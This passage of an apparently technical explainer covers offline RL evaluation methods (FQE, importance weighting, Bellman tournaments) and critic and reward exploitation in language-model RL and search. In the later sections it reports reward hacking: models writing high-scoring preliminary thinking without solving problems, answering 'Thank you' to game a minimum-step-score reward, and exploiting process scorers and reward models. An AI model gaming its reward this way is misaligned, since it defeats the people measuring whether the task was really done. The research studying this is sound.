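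In Paine and colleagues' tests, FQE greatly reduced the overestimation. For the two imitation methods, its ranking of the policies correlated above 0.9 with the true ranking on most tasks. FQE was least reliable for D4PG, whose policies had been freest to exploit their critics. On the humanoid tasks, the correlation for D4PG stayed quite low and the values were still much too high. FQE's critic learned from the same data as D4PG's, so it may have extrapolated in similar ways.

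FQE also has settings, and Paine and colleagues left open how to choose them. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a "chicken-and-egg situation". Their alternative, which compares existing critics without adding settings, worked on Atari games but did worse with continuous actions because the critics were poor.

### Reweighting the recorded returns

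Importance weighting needs no critic. It multiplies each recorded return by how much more likely the new policy was than the behaviour policy to make the same choices, and averages the results:

estimate = average of [ R · π(a₀|s₀)/π̂(a₀|s₀) · π(a₁|s₁)/π̂(a₁|s₁) · … ]

Suppose the behaviour policy pushes the puck 40 cm one time in ten, and we want to evaluate a policy that always does. Only one recorded attempt in 100 contains two such pushes, and it gets a weight of 100. The estimate is right on average, at 0.9. But with 100 attempts, there is a 37% chance that none match, which makes the estimate 0. If two match, it is 1.8, which no policy can earn. A task with ten such choices would need about ten billion attempts for one match. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes this variance as exponential.

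*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) compared FQE, importance weighting, learned models of the environment and several combinations on tasks that each had between 10 and 96 policies with known returns. No method came close to perfect on any measure. The rank correlation was 0.69 on one group of tasks, where the data covered many situations and the policies were trained on the same data. It was only 0.25 on D4RL, where the policies came from separate online training.

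No method was best everywhere. FQE and learned models clearly beat importance weighting on the first group. On D4RL, a version of FQE was best at picking a single policy, but importance weighting was better at ranking the whole set. On tasks where learned models did badly, they gave all the policies similar values, which at least does not favour a bad one. Where FQE did badly, it severely overestimated the poor policies.

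### Predicting returns with several models

A more recent method gives better estimates in some tests. In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) train an ensemble of environment models, run the policy in each, and use the median return as the prediction. They trust this prediction only if the models' errors are about as large as the disagreement among the models. Its average error was 120 on HalfCheetah and 70 on Hopper, compared with 470 and 550 for FQE. These comparisons used data collected to cover a wide range of behaviour, and the HalfCheetah figure leaves out the datasets that failed the check.

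They also used the predictions to tune existing offline algorithms. On ten D4RL tuning tasks, the predictions had a strong and statistically significant correlation with true returns on six, compared with four for FQE and at most one for each of the other methods. Over a larger set of 28 tuning tasks, the correlation was strong and significant on 18, but a user would not know in advance which tasks those were.

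### Can held-out data expose a bad critic?

In ordinary machine learning, one would keep some data back and choose the model with the smallest error on them. This doesn't work directly for critics, as van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, explain. The squared gap between an estimate and its target y has two parts:

E[ (Q̂(s,a) − y)² ] = E[ (Q̂(s,a) − ȳ)² ] + E[ variance of y ]

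Here ȳ is the average target for that state and action. The first part is the squared Bellman error. The second part also depends on the critic, because y contains the critic's estimate for a random next state. A critic can reduce this part by giving different next states similar values, even if their true values differ.

Suppose an action leads equally often to a state that gives a reward of 1 and a state that gives 0, after which the episode ends. With γ = 0.9, the action is worth 0.45. A perfect critic has a mean squared temporal-difference error of 0.20 on the first step and none on the second. A critic that wrongly values the two states at 0.75 and 0.25 has errors of 0.05 and 0.06, so its total is lower. Using more held-out data will not change which critic has the lower error.

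The remedy by van der Laan and colleagues avoids squaring the gap. For each pair of critics i and j, they calculate

| average of (Q̂ᵢ(s,a) − Q̂ⱼ(s,a)) · (Q̂ᵢ(s,a) − yᵢ) |

subtract a penalty that grows with the difference between the two critics, and choose the critic whose worst score against any other is lowest. The random part of the target now averages out. In the example, before the penalty, the perfect critic scores 0 against the flawed one, while the flawed critic scores 0.03 against the perfect one.

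On Hopper, the method often chose more accurately than an earlier tournament by Liu and colleagues. But it can only pick the best of the critics it is given, so it can't correct an error they all share. The analysis also assumes that the data cover whatever the policy does. For example, held-out data on pushes of 10 to 40 cm can't be used to tell which critic is right about a 120 cm push.

### Warning signs during training

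One can also monitor training without estimating any policy's return. In *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose two signs to watch for when using conservative Q-learning.

The first is the critic's average value estimate for the recorded actions. If it rises and then falls, they diagnose overfitting. The critic has pushed the values of other actions so low that the recorded ones look best, so the actor drifts back towards copying the data. They recommend using the policy saved at the peak, or the next saved policy if the actor learns more slowly than the critic.

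The second sign is a training loss that stays high, which indicates underfitting. If CQL's added term is high, the critic still values some unfamiliar actions above the recorded ones, so this sign is directly relevant to exploitation. The researchers first try a larger network and increase α only if that doesn't lower the term. They reduce α if the estimates keep falling even after measures against overfitting.

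They tested these rules on real robots. On a task of picking up an object and placing it in a tray, the recommended policy succeeded in 7 of 9 attempts, while three policies saved later in training succeeded in 4, 4 and 2. With only nine attempts per policy, chance could explain the gap between 7 and 4. The evidence is stronger for two tasks on another robot, where the signs indicated underfitting. For putting a lid on a pot, a larger policy network raised success from 0 of 12 attempts to 9 of 12, and for opening a drawer, from 0 of 12 to 8 of 12.

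What these signs mean depends on the algorithm. A rising average value estimate is reassuring in CQL because CQL deliberately lowers high estimates, but with an unpenalised critic the rise could just be growing overestimation.

### Do critic-based measures foresee a collapse?

Cho and colleagues tested three critic-based measures on policies that had trained offline and were starting to practise. Two of them use the current critic's preference for an action aₜ from the current policy over an action a_off from the pretrained one:

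Δₜ(s) = Q̂ₜ(s,aₜ) − Q̂ₜ(s,a_off)

They calculated the same difference, Δ_final(s), with the critic from the end of the same run, after 400,000 steps. From these they defined two measures:

- The spurious Q-optimism ratio is the share of states where Δₜ is positive and Δ_final is negative.
- The spurious Q-optimism gap is the average size of Δₜ − Δ_final over the states where the two have opposite signs.

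If the current critic scores the new action 0.5 above the old one and the final critic scores it 0.3 below, the state counts towards the ratio and enters the average for the gap as 0.8. The gap also includes states where the current critic wrongly scores the old action higher, so it does not measure optimism alone. A third measure, volatility, is how much the critic's estimates change from one update to the next.

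Cho and colleagues tracked the ratio, the gap and volatility over the first 30,000 steps of practice on four tasks, with three runs each. None of these measures reliably predicted a collapse. The ratio and gap sometimes rose without one, and success sometimes fell sharply without a clear rise in either. High volatility did not always lead to a collapse, and severe collapses occurred without any distinctive change in volatility.

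The ratio and gap were unreliable even though they used a critic from the end of training, which had learned from hundreds of thousands of further steps. They could not have given a warning during training anyway, because that critic did not yet exist. Critic-based signs can work for more extreme failures: in the experiments by Bu, Peng and colleagues, early growth in the estimates helped predict which critics would explode. But a policy can also collapse while its critic's values remain at an ordinary scale.

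### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Karwowski and colleagues proved that one can stop before the true return falls if one knows a limit on how wrong the objective is. Their rule is for a wrong reward function, and it measures the error as the angle θ between the written reward and the true one, treating both as lists of numbers. Let ‖R‖ be the length of the written reward, ignoring any part that no policy can affect. The rule is to stop when

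gain in written return / change in behaviour < sin θ · ‖R‖

where the change in behaviour is the distance between the old and new occupancy measures. If a step makes an angle φ with the written reward, it gains ‖R‖ cos φ per unit of distance. The step can lower the true return only if φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ.

In the earlier example with two behaviours, the true return is 2x − y and the written reward is 2x + y. The angle between them is 53°, so the threshold is 1.79. At first, optimisation raises the written reward by 2.24 per unit of distance, which is above the threshold, so it may continue. After x reaches its limit, raising y adds only 1 per unit, so optimisation stops under the rule, just before the true return starts to fall.

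The rule must allow for every true reward within the angle, so it often stops too soon. If the written reward in this example had been correct, stopping at the same point would have earned 2.5 out of a possible 4. In the tests by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every fall in the true return but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

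Guessing too small an angle removes the protection. In the example, assuming θ is 20° gives a threshold of 0.76, and the policy continues to a true return of 0. Occupancy measures also take a lot of computation in large environments. The method is harder to apply to a learned critic, because an offline actor's objective generally has no fixed angle with the true return. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from an accurate but resource-intensive way of judging the true reward, but this requires the kind of measurement one hoped to avoid.

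### Spending a small number of real trials

A few real trials can reveal a severe failure. Ten attempts with each policy will almost always distinguish a success rate of 75% from one of 4%, which is roughly the drop that best-of-4 caused in Kim and colleagues' robot tests. Fine-tuning a setting takes far more attempts. For a difference between 75% and 65% to be twice its standard error, each policy needs about 170. Trial results are noisy, but unlike the critic's errors, the noise is not biased towards policies that exploit the critic.

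Bandit algorithms use trials more efficiently by giving more of them to policies that have done well or have had few so far. Fellows and colleagues found that one such method needed between 5,000 and 36,000 environment samples to match their offline tuning on four tasks, and that it did not match it within the budget on Walker2d.

Trials used to choose a policy are no longer available for improving it. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to divide a limited number of trials between the two. Its method fits a straight line to each policy's recent results to forecast how it will do with more practice, then uses the forecasts to decide which policy to train next. This made better use of the trials than committing to one policy or dividing them equally. But a straight-line forecast could lead the method to abandon a good policy during a temporary drop. In Cho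 and colleagues' tests of warm-start training, the average success rate had a large early drop but finished well above its initial level.

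## Do learned values get exploited in the same way in language models?

Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, but they usually use the critic differently. The model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token (a word or part of one). On a maths problem, the reward is typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard actor-critic algorithm for this, samples whole responses and makes their tokens more or less likely depending on the result. Its critic estimates V̂(s), the expected return from the text so far, and PPO subtracts this estimate from the observed return as a baseline.

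### A baseline that the policy cannot climb

With R for the observed return, the policy's parameters move on average in the direction

E[ ∇log π(a|s) · (R − V̂(s)) ]

The baseline depends on the text so far but not on the next token, so its average contribution is zero:

V̂(s) · Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = V̂(s) · ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = V̂(s) · ∇1 = 0

Suppose two next tokens are equally likely, and one leads to a correct answer 80% of the time and the other 40%. Let the policy's only parameter be the log-odds of the better token. With the correct baseline of 0.6, the average update is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.22. With a badly wrong baseline of 10, the average update is still 0.1, but the standard deviation is 4.7. The critic's error makes learning much noisier, but on average it does not push the policy towards text that the critic overrates.

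This result is exact for the plain policy gradient. PPO also reuses each batch for several updates and clips large policy changes. Which changes it clips depends on the sign of the advantage, so a bad baseline can still bias its updates somewhat.

### How bootstrapping lets the errors back in

PPO usually reduces noise further by mixing the observed return with the critic's later estimates. Without discounting, this method, generalised advantage estimation, computes

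Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …, with δₜ = rₜ + V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

At λ = 1, the later estimates cancel, leaving R − V̂(sₜ). At λ = 0, training favours the token with the higher critic estimate for the next state, so it will favour the worse token if the critic in the example estimates a 70% chance of success after that token and 50% after the better one.

With the usual setting of λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, for a token 100 steps before the end. Nearly all the remaining weight goes to the critic's estimates at later tokens. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that the actor can use any value function without additional bias. But their derivation removes only the baseline V̂(sₜ), and the estimates at later tokens remain when λ is below 1.

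Yuan and colleagues showed that a biased critic can seriously harm a model that reasons at length before it answers. As is common, they initialised the critic from a reward model, which is trained to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. The critic's estimates therefore rose as a response went on, which made the advantages too high, especially for early tokens. The model's responses soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell. Because the reward came from a rule that checks only the final answer, they attribute the shortening to the biased advantages. The critic's error lowered the true return even though the reward was correct, but the policy did not have to search for this error, which was present from the start.

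Their remedy first trains the critic on complete returns from a fixed policy. During the main training, the critic keeps learning from complete returns (λ = 1), while the actor uses a lower λ. With the actor's λ at 0.99, accuracy on problems from AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 5.6% with ordinary PPO to 41.9%. With the actor's λ at 1, accuracy was only 29.4%, so the benefit of less noise outweighed the harm from some bias.

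*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) added further changes and reached 60% on AIME 2024. Accuracy was 11% without the critic's initial training and 33% without separate λ values for actor and critic. The actor's λ was 1 − 1/(0.05·l) for a response of l tokens, so an early token's advantage depended mostly on the critic's estimates over roughly the next twentieth of the response. The actor thus relied heavily on its critic and still improved, probably because PPO keeps sampling new responses, which lets the critic learn from the current policy's actual results.

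### Critics that predict well and rank badly

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested how accurate PPO's critics are on maths problems. It measured the true value of a partial solution by having the model complete it 256 times and counting the correct answers. When a 7-billion-parameter model proposed five possible next steps, its critic picked the best one at close to the chance rate of 20% for most of training. The critics still looked well trained by the usual measure, because their predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns.

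A critic, like the robot critics in their test, can do well on this measure just by distinguishing easy situations from hard ones. Most steps also barely change the chance of success, so the differences the critic has to detect are small.

VinePPO, their alternative, drops the critic and estimates the value of each step by averaging the results of nine new completions from it. It identified the best next step much more reliably than the critic did. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it matched PPO's best accuracy with about a third as many updates and in about two thirds of the wall-clock time, even though each update took up to twice as long.

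### Why GRPO drops the critic

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives every token in response i the advantage

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each token in a correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each token in an incorrect one gets −0.58. RLOO, a similar method, subtracts the average reward of the other responses and does not divide by the standard deviation. Neither method has a learned value for the policy to exploit, though a policy can still exploit a faulty reward.

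Removing the critic also saves memory. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate that a 7-billion-parameter critic and its optimiser need 112 GB. But without a critic, every step in a correct response gets the same credit, including the mistakes. Yue and colleagues therefore think that methods with a critic can ultimately perform better, if the critic can be trained well. Their critic-based method scored 60% on AIME 2024, compared with 47% for GRPO and 50% for DAPO, an improved critic-free method, on the same base model.

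### When search maximises the estimate

The risk is greater when a system chooses text for its high predicted value. A process reward model scores each step of a solution. If it learns to predict whether the solution will end in a correct answer, its score is a value estimate. Choosing the highest-scoring steps then puts the same kind of optimisation pressure on that estimate as best-of-N did for the robot.

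In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained such a scorer on the results of completing solutions from each step. They compared two ways of using it on 500 competition maths problems. Best-of-N scores only complete solutions. Beam search writes N versions of the first step, keeps the N/M with the highest scores, writes M continuations of each, and repeats for up to 40 rounds. Both methods then add up the scores of solutions that reach the same answer and choose the answer with the highest total.

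Beam search clearly beat best-of-N with small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew towards 256 solutions, and it often fell behind. On the easiest two of five difficulty levels, beam search became less accurate as the budget rose from 4 to 16, 64 and 256, while best-of-N did not. On the third and fourth levels, beam search was consistently better, and on the hardest neither made much progress. The model already solves most easy problems, so a search that follows the scorer's errors can replace more correct answers with wrong ones there.

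Some solutions also showed signs of exploitation, either ending in repetitive steps that added nothing or having only one or two steps. Looking several steps ahead before scoring generally did worse than the other methods for the same budget. Snell and colleagues had first tried a scorer trained on human labels for another model's solutions, but even best-of-N easily exploited it.

Guided search can fall behind repeated sampling without making answers worse. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a case in which repeated sampling overtook guided search at 4 samples and led by about 20% at 32. Guided search generally kept improving in these tests, but more slowly than repeated sampling.

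Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, propose a formula for when to stop widening a search. If one candidate is correct, its true quality is Δ above the others', and the scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, they predict that search helps up to about

n = 1 + exp( Δ²/2σ² )

candidates, or 8 when Δ = 2σ. Beyond this, the highest score among the wrong candidates is on average above the correct one's. But the errors in this model don't favour wrong steps, so search remains better than picking at random.

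In their experiments, scoring 16 candidates per step with a process reward model raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. When the language model's own confidence was used as the score instead, accuracy fell by 5.4 points for one model and 3.9 for another, and stayed level for a third. The largest fall is only about 1.5 times its standard error.

### Adding up step scores

Training against step scores can fail faster than search does. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model to maximise the sum of its future step scores, as reinforcement learning normally does with rewards. Training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five maths benchmarks was about 30, compared with 39.5 before training. It had learned to write preliminary thinking that scored highly without ever solving the problem. Adding a reward for correct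 answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

Their scorer learned from human judgements of whether each step was correct, so its scores were not forecasts of success. Summing forecasts would also be a mistake, because each one already covers the whole remaining solution, so the sum counts the same success many times. A ten-step solution with a forecast of 80% at every step would total 8, while a three-step solution with a forecast of 95% at every step would total only 2.85. Adding the changes between successive forecasts avoids this, because the total is the last forecast minus the first.

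Cheng and colleagues instead valued a solution by its lowest step score, so extra high-scoring steps could not make up for a bad one. The average benchmark score rose to 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 from rewarding only correct answers. But by training step 270 the policy was exploiting this version too, giving empty or irrelevant responses such as "Thank you", which contain no incorrect step. Combining the lowest score with answer checks on a tenth of the problems prevented this and gave the best result, 53.3.

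### Wrong forecasts and wrong rewards

Similar curves appear when a policy optimises a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a response. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained reward models on the judgements of a larger "gold" model, which stood in for people. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and measured the gold score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives their formula as

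gold score = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL

Here KL is the divergence from the initial policy, and α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero when d is e times larger, where the KL divergence is 7.4 times its value at the peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the score peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4 nats and returns to zero at 55 nats. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score available at a given divergence. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, but the gap between the two scores was about the same as for smaller policies.

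*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also accounts for the amount of training data. With M training comparisons and a KL budget of K, performance grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the initial policy no longer helps, and raising M from 10,000 to a million improves performance by only about 22%.

The curves resemble those for an exploited critic, but here the reward model itself is wrong, so more experience with the same reward won't fix it. Correcting it requires new judgements from people or a substitute for them. By contrast, a value model that predicts whether a step will lead to a correct answer can be checked against actual outcomes. If search finds steps that it overrates, training it on completions from those steps should lower their scores.

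### Safer ways to use the estimates

In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a value model on 2.5 million solutions and used it to choose between blocks of 4,096 tokens. With 256 solutions per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method averaged 45.7% accuracy on four maths competitions, compared with 39.7% for a simple majority vote.

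The gain depended on how they picked the final answer. They used a vote weighted by predicted value, so a wrong answer had to score well in several solutions to win. When they instead took the solution with the highest predicted value, search did not produce this gain. Without search, the weighted vote already reached 43.2%.

The value model had learned from the small model's completions, and it helped larger models less. Its advantage over a majority vote was 5.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 1.4 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. On AIME 2025, search lowered the larger model's accuracy from 67.0% to 59.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger model's solutions were becoming too unfamiliar to the value model, and they recommend training new value models for stronger policies.

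### Critics for long agent tasks

Critic-free training is now common. *What and When to Distill* (2026) credits GRPO, RLOO and similar methods with making training more scalable than PPO. But these methods give one score to a whole response, which is especially crude for an agent that takes dozens of actions, so researchers have returned to critics for these tasks, often using ones that need less memory and computation. *Odysseus* (2026) trains a model to play games of over 100 turns with a small critic that makes one estimate per turn, because a large critic that scores every token nearly doubles memory and computation. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) finds that critics' estimates change mainly between turns, and *VETTA* (2026) combines estimates for turns and tokens in one lightweight critic. *ProAct* (2026) uses simulated continuations instead of a learned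 critic, because learned critics often made training unstable.

Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, repeated the ranking test on agents that do household tasks or shop online. PPO's critic ranked pairs of actions fairly well near the end of a task, but its accuracy was close to chance far from the end. Their method, SCALE, adds a second output that predicts whether the task will succeed. It gives an action credit for raising this prediction and uses the real outcome as the final value. The table gives success rates in per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model. The rates for the last two benchmarks are averaged over four attempts per task.

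| Benchmark | PPO | GRPO | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.4 | 77.6 | 97.4 |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 24.0 | 49.1 | 66.5 |
| WebShop (shopping) | 68.7 | 66.1 | 83.8 |
| BFCL-v4 (tool use) | 34.8 | 37.5 | 44.3 |
| AppWorld (apps) | 27.4 | 30.7 | 42.9 |

PPO beat GRPO on two benchmarks and lost on three, so dropping the critic does not always help. SCALE gives its success predictions less weight when they are inaccurate. With an 8-billion-parameter model, removing this adjustment lowered scores on the last two benchmarks by 3 to 4 points. However, SCALE measures accuracy over all situations together, and Kazemnejad and colleagues' critics did well on a similar measure even though they ranked possible next steps almost at random.
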